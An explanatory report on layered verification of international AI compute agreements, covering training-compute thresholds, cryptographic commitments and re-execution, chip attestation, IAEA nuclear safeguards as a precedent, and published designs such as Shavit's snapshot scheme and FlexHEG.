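# Layered verification of AI agreements: combining cryptographic proofs, chip attestation and on-site inspection

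## What has to be verified, by whom, and with what layers

Verification in arms control and AI governance means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they agreed to do. Most proposals for AI agreements would limit how states and companies train and use the largest models, and most of the checks start with the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, the machines fill buildings that outsiders can find, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms leave no comparable physical trace, and anyone who has them can copy them.

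Governments are still some way from such an agreement. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Researchers from both countries have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn a governance goal into a concrete claim that someone can check.

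### An example rule and an example site

An agreement might require anyone training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to declare the run and get approval first. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP.

California's SB 53 already places obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds four that set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation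 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would also prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP and monitor every run above 10^22 FLOP.

Now take an imaginary site with 100,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, drawing 100 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip with its share of the server. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. All these figures are illustrative. The arithmetic runs as follows:

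- Whole site: 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^26 by this gives 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.
- A tenth of the site: 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^26 by this gives 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

| Chips in use | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
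| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days |

A cheater can therefore make a run harder to detect by spreading it over more time. Either of the first two routes to 10^26 FLOP uses about 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but the slower one draws only a tenth of the site's normal load. The choice of limit matters at least as much, because under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the site could finish a forbidden run between two weekly inspections.

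### Why a promise, a chip's report or a visit falls short

A signed promise gives the other side nothing to check. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government explained how this would work. Regular self-reporting adds detail, but a party that intends to cheat can falsify its own reports. Doubt about the other side can also prevent a promise from being made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites JD Vance, the US vice president, who did not know whether his country should pause dangerous AI development, since China might carry on.

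The chips themselves could supply evidence, since many can sign a report that identifies the device and its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Such reports from all 100,000 chips would be useful, but approved firmware can run a forbidden training job as easily as a permitted one, and a chip in an undeclared building doesn't have to report. The signatures could also be forged. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that industry built confidential computing, the family of chip security features behind many such proposals, for commercial use and not to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

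Inspectors could visit and count the racks, but they would learn little about what the chips were doing, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same from the aisle as one answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the step from locating a data centre to determining its use "a large leap". A two-day visit would also cover less than one per cent of the 289 days in the slower version of the example. Letting inspectors read the machines' memory would help, but it would reveal the Prover's most valuable secrets to them. Harack points out that both sides can examine a computer program in advance to confirm that it retains only what the check requires, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

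### The Prover and the Verifier

The field borrows the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover runs the chips and must show that it complies, and the Verifier checks its claims. The Prover may be a single company answering to a regulator. In the hardest case, the Prover is a state working with its companies, and it can enlist the data centre's staff, the power utility and perhaps the firm that designed the chips. The Verifier is then a rival state. Under a treaty between two such states, each is both Prover and Verifier, so each must accept at home any intrusion it demands of the other.

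The Verifier mainly fears holding back its own AI programme while the Prover secretly trains a forbidden model. If the Prover cheats only when it expects to escape detection, checks can work by making a violation risky, even if they don't make it impossible.

The Prover fears theft of its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because a spy who copies the weights file has the model. Training methods and data are nearly as sensitive, and the UN board warns that even a site's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. Baker and colleagues note that a monitoring device supplied by the Verifier might also conceal functions for espionage or sabotage.

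The Verifier has secrets too. In Harack's example, a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain knowledge about biological weapons. A Prover that saw the test in advance could also prepare a model to pass it.

These fears place conflicting demands on the design, because almost anything that lets the Verifier see more also lets it steal more. Cankaya and colleagues turn them into two engineering requirements for their monitoring device. It must prevent the Prover from smuggling significant amounts of information past it, and prevent the Verifier from using it to extract the Prover's proprietary information.

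### Checking a record without reading it

Part of the way out comes from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches it. A party that hands over the string has therefore made a commitment: it has fixed the file's contents without revealing them. (If the contents are easy to guess, the party mixes in a secret random number first, so that the other side cannot test its guesses.)

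Suppose on 3 March a declared training run at the example site goes from step 40,000 to step 40,100. The Prover saves the model's weights at both steps and the data used between them. It hashes these three files and sends the hashes to the Verifier, which learns nothing about the model from them.

In June the Verifier picks this stretch of the run at random and issues a challenge. The Prover must bring the files to an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers that examines confidential records and releases only an agreed verdict. The computers hash the files again. If the results match the hashes from March, nobody has changed the files since. In a second test, called re-execution, the computers load the weights from step 40,000, repeat the hundred steps on the recorded data and compare the outcome with the weights saved at step 40,100.

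The two tests detect different kinds of deception. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies the same method to commercial AI services, matching hashes show that the record is intact and matching numbers show that the computation was right. The numbers need only agree within a tolerance, because floating-point results vary slightly between hardware and software configurations. Keeping such records takes time and storage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites one system for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, that slowed the work by 11 to 36 per cent and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples.

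Neither test covers work that the Prover left out of the record. All the hashes from March could match while 10,000 other chips trained something else. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting network taps, devices that copy or hash the traffic on a data link, on every line between the data centre and the outside world, so that the Prover no longer chooses what is recorded at the site's boundary. The Prover could still run a secret job, but it would have trouble getting the results out unrecorded.

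Digital signatures let a verifier check who produced a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer uses a secret key to sign the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a report of which device it is and what firmware and settings it runs. Secure boot complements attestation by preventing the chip from starting with unapproved firmware. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, so a manufacturer that kept a copy, or an attacker who extracted the key from the chip, could forge a report that passes the check.

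Every check has a root of trust, which is a component, key or organisation that the parties must take on faith because nothing further checks it. For attestation, the root includes the chip's key and the company that installed it; for re-execution, it includes the computers in the auditing environment. Cankaya and colleagues try to place their root of trust "in physics" by using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that the Prover can watch every hash on its way to the Verifier but cannot change it. The root matters a great deal when a regime combines several checks. If the auditing environment re-executes work on the same model of chip whose attestations it is supposed to back up, one hidden flaw in that chip could make both checks unreliable, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

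### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that the Verifier has to establish, two about work the Prover has declared and two about undeclared work.

Subgoal 1A requires declared work to be what the Prover says it is. A Prover would fail it by declaring a month of weather simulation at the example site but training a language model instead.

Subgoal 1B is to verify that declared work obeys the rule. An honest declaration can still reveal a violation, such as an unapproved run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

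Subgoal 2A is that known data centres do no undeclared work. In this example, the Prover declares all the work done on 90,000 of the site's 100,000 chips and none of the work done on the other 10,000. The Verifier can respond with compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work adds up to all the work the chips could have done. The site can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so the undeclared work should leave a gap of about 10^25 FLOP. But the Prover can hide the gap by claiming that its declared jobs ran on all 100,000 chips at 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip instead of 4 × 10^14. The Verifier then has to judge whether those jobs should have run that slowly.

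Subgoal 2B is to verify that no data centre or stock of chips is hidden. The same 10,000 chips might sit in a building the Prover never declared.

If all four claims hold, no large-scale violation is possible, because all large-scale work is either declared or undeclared. The table, simplified from the analysis by Baker and colleagues, shows where each kind of check can help.

| Kind of check | 1A: declared work is accurate | 1B: declared work obeys the rule | 2A: no undeclared work at known sites | 2B: no hidden sites or chips |
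|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports signed by the chips about their work | yes | yes | yes | only if chips refuse to run forbidden or unlicensed work |
| Network taps | yes | – | yes | – |
| Re-execution of sampled work | yes | – | – | – |
| Tests in an auditing environment | – | yes | – | – |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | – | – | yes | – |
| Chain of custody (tracking chips from factory to destruction) | – | – | – | yes |
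| Satellite images and inspections of suspect sites | – | – | – | partly |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row looks best but is the least predictable, because it depends on how many people a violation needs and how loyal they are. It is attractive because states could start on it with little preparation. The technical rows need more work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined Prover could get around both the chip-based checks and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes building taps that can keep up with the full speed of the links between servers as an open problem.

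A regime therefore needs at least one good check in every column, and preferably several independent sets of checks, so that one set can reveal a violation when another fails. Each such set is a layer, and Baker and colleagues outline six. Extra layers in one column do not make up for a gap in another. The regime is about as strong as its weakest column, because a Prover that wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught.

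That column may well be 2B. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part to fail as the limit falls. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-class chips, if nobody tries to disguise them. A tenth of the example site, moved elsewhere, would be right at that threshold. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone actively conceals them, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

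A Prover may also spread a violation over several columns. It could do half of a secret run, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, on undeclared time at the known site and the other half in a hidden building, keeping each part under the limit. To leave a margin for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part of the problem at half the threshold for the whole, and halving it again where the parts divide further. With four subgoals, each set of checks would have to detect 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which a tenth of the example site performs in 72 days.

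## How nuclear safeguards combine accounting, seals and cameras

The closest working precedent for a layered verification regime is nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. IAEA inspectors began working in the field in 1962, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Accounting for that material is the main layer, while seals, cameras and sensors maintain inspectors' knowledge of the material between visits. When the IAEA (2014) explained how it would tailor safeguards to each state, it stressed that accounting, verified in the field, would remain at the core.

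### Balancing the books

Each plant, or part of a plant, has its own account. The operator records every batch of nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes in a reactor, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA. Some states also publish some of this data. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) gives yearly figures for the plutonium that Japan recovers from spent fuel, turns into new fuel and loads into reactors.

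About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, a measured list of everything on hand. Inspectors compare the list with the ledger, count the items and check their identity. They also measure a random sample with their own instruments and send small amounts of material to a laboratory. The balance equation, as the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives it, then compares the books with the inventory:

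MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the inventory at the start of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. Its books show 530 kg at the end of the year, so if the operator finds only 527 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

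How worrying that is depends on the form of the material. In a store of complete fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. A plant that handles powders and liquids will almost never get zero, because every measurement has some error and material clings to the equipment. Analysts therefore combine the errors of all the measurements into one standard deviation for the whole balance, and typically investigate a MUF that exceeds two or three times that figure (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). If the standard deviation in the example were 2 kg, a MUF of 3 kg would raise no alarm, and a real theft of 3 kg probably wouldn't either.

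An operator that removes material can let the loss show in the books and hope it passes for measurement error, or leave the books unchanged, so that some containers hold less than the records state. Only an inspector who measures one of those containers will detect the second method. Inspectors therefore audit the books and take their own measurements. The IAEA has to use the operator's figure for any category of material that inspectors do not measure, so it still has to trust the operator to some extent.

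### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA bases its detection goals on what a state would need to make a nuclear weapon. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline for detecting missing material depends on how long the state would need to turn it into metal weapon parts.

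| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | one month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

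The detection goals in the last column are from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. They apply where the IAEA has not yet concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA may allow more time where it has reached that conclusion.

Inspectors decide how many items to measure by choosing a low (20 per cent), medium (50 per cent) or high (90 per cent) chance of picking at least one falsified item. The real chance of detection is lower if the instrument can miss a falsified item. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent or less.

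Accounting cannot meet these goals at large plants. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) considers a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. If it processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year and measures its input to within one per cent, the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

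The figure follows from the normal distribution. The standard deviation is 1 per cent of the plutonium passing through such a plant, or about 75 kg. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 123 kg. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 123 kg to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time. Removing 8 kg would set it off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing has been removed.

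Closing the balance every week would reduce the error, since less plutonium passes through in a week. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week.

### Seals and cameras between visits

The second layer starts with containment, meaning the walls, tanks and casks that hold the material. Inspectors put a seal across the opening. The seal only has to show that someone has opened the container, so it doesn't need to be strong. Some seals are wires or fibre-optic cables joined by a body with unique markings. Others contain battery-powered electronics that monitor a fibre-optic loop, log every opening and protect the log with cryptography. At the next visit the inspector has to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, because someone could have cut a hole in the container and left the seal intact.

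Cameras watch storage pools and the routes material takes. Unattended radiation detectors count fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. At some research reactors, sensors measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water. The IAEA uses these readings to calculate how much power the reactor has produced and whether it could have made undeclared plutonium.

Seals and cameras maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. An inspector who measured a cask in January and finds it properly sealed in June does not need to measure it again. The root of trust is largely the IAEA's own equipment, although the agency shares some devices with states or operators under special procedures. The IAEA has outside experts review the security of its equipment.

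A worker may cut a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft. The IAEA ultimately resolves such cases by measuring the material. Containment and surveillance therefore reduce the accounting work but cannot replace it. Kuperman and colleagues note that the pipes, valves, pumps and tanks of a reprocessing plant leave many places where neither a seal nor a camera is practical.

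Inspectors use a dual system for material that is hard to measure again. The IAEA's 2001 definition requires every plausible diversion path to be covered by two devices that work independently and do not share "a common tampering or failure mode". Two different kinds of seal would qualify, as would a seal and a camera. A second camera of the same kind is only a backup, because a loss of lighting would disable both cameras but not a seal. The 2022 edition still recommends dual measures for such material but omits the wording about common failure, which is the part an AI regime most needs to copy.

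### When a layer failed

At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kg of plutonium, or nearly nine significant quantities, built up in the glove boxes used to process powder. According to WISE International, officials had known of the problem since 1988 but did not report the discrepancy until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, raised it. The group got the figure from the IAEA.

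Kuperman and colleagues observe that when material goes missing through hold-up of this kind, nobody can rule out a diversion until someone finds it, which may mean dismantling and cleaning the equipment. Inspectors will often be wrong if they raise the alarm at once, but they may miss their deadline if they wait for an explanation.

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant in Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes extracted. By April the government had lowered the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

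UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* describes how the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take its own samples from the plant's tanks of liquid waste, and found that its measurements differed from the operator's declarations. The operator then improved its methods, and the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted anything. The inspectors could check the declarations because the waste was still in the tanks years after the operator had measured it badly.

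At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, material accounts revealed a leak that the leak detection had missed. A broken pipe had spilled 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a shielded cell. The fuel contained around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. The leak lasted about eight months, which the UK's nuclear inspectorate attributed partly to failings over the leak detection equipment, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports. The accounts then showed that less material was leaving the plant than had entered it, and a camera inspection found the liquid on 20 April 2005.

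Accounting worked as a backup at THORP, but it was slow to reveal the leak. The IAEA's goal is to detect any diversion of plutonium in used fuel within three months. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) also blames operators for failing to monitor process indicators. Instruments that share no parts can still fail together if they all depend on the same inattentive staff.

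### Looking for what a state has not declared

Even perfect accounting of the nuclear material at declared plants would not reveal an undeclared one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. The IAEA had been checking known sites and had few means of finding hidden ones, a distinction also used in discussing AI agreements.

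In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement that each state can sign. A state that signs must report on more of its activities, including uranium mining, nuclear research, the manufacture of related equipment and the buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors gain access to more places and may take environmental samples there. A cotton cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which reveal what people handled in the room.

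The IAEA combines its information about a state in a process it calls State evaluation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors and their instruments collect, and what comes from other sources, including satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and tips from other states. A group of analysts compares all three. If one country reports exporting uranium and the buyer reports no matching delivery, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

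The analysts also map the routes by which the state could acquire a significant quantity. For example, it could divert used fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. This map lets the IAEA concentrate its checks on the most important steps. If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with an Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

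That conclusion allows the IAEA to reduce some of its checks at declared plants, reasoning that it would notice the hidden plant a cheater would need next. Kuperman and colleagues doubt this, because the IAEA might not find the hidden plant and the state could send the material to another country. Their objection applies to any layered design that saves money by reducing checks in one layer because another looks strong, since the Verifier loses the benefit of having two layers and may not realize it.

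### Counting chips, and accounting for what they did

The nuclear method suits chips well because they are separate items, so the balance should be exactly zero. If the 100,000-chip example site receives 2,000 new chips and sends 1,500 broken ones for destruction, its books should show 100,500. If inspectors find 100,480, 20 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference. Inspectors would have to watch for dummy chips, as they watch for dummies with fuel assemblies. Krawec proposes a hardware inventory report modeled on the IAEA's lists, but rates it as hard to introduce for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

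It is harder to define how many missing chips are significant, because the number depends on how often the Verifier counts the chips. A stolen chip becomes a greater threat every day it runs, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium poses the same threat however long it is stored. With four subgoals, each set of checks in the example had to detect 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. About 2,000 chips would perform that much in a year, and about 24,000 in a month.

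The computation itself is more like plutonium powder, which has to be measured rather than counted. A Prover with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000 by claiming that all of them ran a tenth slower, disguising the diversion as measurement error. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of one per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, based on operating experience. There are no comparable figures for AI yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study that measures how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

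The analogy fails at the last term of the balance equation, because computation has no closing inventory. Plutonium removed from a store in March is still missing in June, so an inspector who finds a broken seal can check for a loss by weighing what is left. But a chip used in March to train a forbidden model looks and weighs the same as one that stood idle, and swabbing the server room would not distinguish them. Saved checkpoints and electricity records may remain as evidence, but only if someone kept them at the time, and the Prover will not volunteer the checkpoints of a secret run.

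Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible. That standard is sensible for nuclear material because inspectors who discover tampering can measure the material again. A Verifier that discovers tampering with AI chips would know it had lost track of them, but couldn't use the evidence to reconstruct the computation it missed. Monitoring devices only support the accounts in a nuclear plant, but a data centre's accounts would have to come from such devices, so the case for dual systems is stronger in data centres.

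With a reliable chip count, the Verifier can at least put an upper bound on the computation it missed. If all monitoring at the example site failed for three days, the Verifier could not find out what the chips had done, but it could work out that at their normal speed they had performed no more than about 10^25 FLOP. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, it could assume the worst and count that amount against the Prover's limit. But if the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a seven-hour gap would be long enough to hide an entire forbidden run.

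## Choosing among the published designs, 2023 to 2026

Computation leaves no material that inspectors can measure afterwards, so verification needs a record made while the chips are working. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips make this record themselves. Later authors kept much of this scheme and disagree mainly about which parts a hostile state could defeat.

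### Shavit's scheme from end to end

If the example site adopts the scheme, its chips run firmware that interrupts their work at random moments, about once every ten days. A large model is too big for one chip, so each chip holds only part of the weights, called a shard. The firmware copies the shard to storage that the Prover controls, hashes it and keeps the hash where no other program can change it. The timing is random because the Prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

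The Prover also keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints of the full model. It gives the Verifier only hashes of these, and must name the transcript that explains each snapshot.

Each month the Verifier picks some chips at random. An inspector visits the site, or the Prover sends the servers to a neutral location after removing sensitive parts such as storage. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that a Prover with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide.

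In the last step, an auditing environment that both sides trust re-executes segments of the transcript and checks that the resulting model contains a piece closely matching the shard from the inspected chip. This links the Prover's records to its hardware. If the Prover leaves a run out of the records, the chips that did the work will hold snapshots that match no transcript.

### How many chips to inspect

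The chance that one inspected chip exposes a secret run is the chance that the run used that chip, multiplied by the chance that the chip took a snapshot during the run:

q = (chips used ÷ all chips) × (1 − e^(−f × t))

Here f is the average number of snapshots per day, and t is the number of days the chip has spent on the run. To catch the run with probability p, the Verifier has to inspect s chips:

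s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

The table applies this to the example site, with one snapshot every ten days and a 90 per cent chance of detection.

| Secret run | Chips used | Duration | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 289 days | 24 over the whole run |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | about 240 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 7 hours | about 80 |

(The first row assumes that a chip has worked on the run for 30 days when the inspector arrives.)

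The seven-hour run is easier to catch than the one that takes a month. Few chips take a snapshot in seven hours, but the run uses every chip, and the hashes are still there when the inspector comes. Lengthening a run doesn't help the Prover much, because the chips it uses go through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that training for up to 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

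These figures count only work done beyond the limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit looks the same as one from a legal run, so Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch every run above 10^26 FLOP, a regime would have to set H, the threshold in its calculations, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The inspectorate could be fairly small. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 FLOP with 90 per cent probability within a month of its end. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

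### What the scheme assumed, and what survived

The calculation is reliable only if the transcripts are genuine, and Shavit left open how to detect fake ones. The re-execution test comes from proof-of-learning, a method for showing who trained a model, and researchers have found ways to fool the original version. A state hiding a forbidden run would be harder to stop than an ordinary forger because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the fake than it used on the run.

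Shavit suggests making the Prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. Committing to the data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model may generate its own data during training. The Verifier could also require every run to start from random weights produced by a known procedure. Otherwise the Prover could pass off one long run as several short ones.

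A larger gap is that the firmware cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips from logging until someone solves this problem. If the Prover at the example site reserved 10,000 chips for weather forecasts, the scheme could not verify what those chips were used for.

The scheme also assumes that advanced models will still need large numbers of data-centre chips, that older chips without the required security features will matter less over time, and that the company signing the firmware has not conspired with the Prover. The last assumption is especially weak when the Prover is a state with its own chip industry.

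Later authors kept the random sampling, the re-execution, the shared auditing environment and the register of chip owners, but put less trust in the AI chip's own firmware. Baker and colleagues kept on-chip logging as only one of six layers and extended re-execution from training to inference.

### Access in place of technology

States could verify a good deal without any special chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without the suspect's permission. It needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Tracking the location of chips or having them report forbidden uses requires rules for chipmakers. Nvidia has already sold graphics cards that detect when they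 are being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

For each method, the paper describes a way to evade it and names other methods that could fill the gap. For example, a satellite may miss an underground data centre, but the building will still draw a lot of electricity. Some evasions would work against several methods, though. The paper mentions disguising a data centre as a power station, which would probably explain away both its heat and its electrical equipment.

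Most of the ten methods look for buildings, chips or money, and reveal little about what a known chip is computing. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips to detect a forbidden run at a declared site. Their approach is best at finding hidden sites (subgoal 2B) and weak at detecting undeclared work at known ones (2A).

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies more heavily on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, and they assume that governments are strongly committed to making an agreement work. Both worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

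To track chips, the inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure they aren't moved. Several servers could instead verify a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. But an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, says inspections could start almost immediately.

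To prevent large training runs, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while chips that answer users need to send out only text. A site could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors would check the equipment without needing to see the Prover's code.

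Rough figures show how well a limit on outgoing data might work. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ansari cites a training system that synchronised its distant parts once every 38 minutes. A group sending out the whole model that often would need about 90 megabytes per second. If it instead produced 100,000 words or word fragments per second for users, at four bytes each, it would need less than half a megabyte per second. A limit between the two would stop the training, although better compression of the updates would narrow the gap.

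An isolated group of 128 of the example chips could still train a model by itself. It would take 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 226 days to reach 10^24, so the method is very strong when the compute limit is high but needs support when the limit is low.

MIRI suggests another option, chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. Companies already sell chips that specialise in running models, but a determined state might manage to train on them, so engineers would have to build the restriction into the chips.

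Scher and Thiergart's design still needs some trusted computers. If inspectors want to confirm what a declared job was, part of it has to be re-executed in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### A second processor beside every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) use a separate processor, instead of the AI chip, to keep records. As Ansari describes the design, this small guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and monitors the instructions and data that pass between them. It can count FLOP and hash the training data. By accounting for all of the chip's work, it can also support a claim that the chip did not do something. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and may blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

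The guarantee processor is simpler than an AI chip and so should be easier to secure, but both sides still have to trust whoever designed and built it. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rivals could review an existing open-source design or develop a new one together, justifying every choice. They worry that a designer could plant subtle weaknesses, as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing in two American encryption standards.

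If the rivals cannot cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could then exploit a secret flaw in its own processor without causing a mismatch, but the comparison would miss an error in the shared specification. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other.

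Inspectors would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. Suppose a cheater slips compromised devices into production and the tests recognise every one they examine:

- With 10,000 compromised devices, enough for a tenth of the example site, the chance of discovery exceeds 99.9 per cent.
- With 1,000, it is 63 per cent.
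- With one, it is 0.1 per cent.

Sampling therefore protects well against secret large-scale training but gives almost no protection against theft, because, according to the paper, an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about timing and estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

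### Six layers, or a shared data centre

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Each layer should be able to cover all four subgoals by itself.

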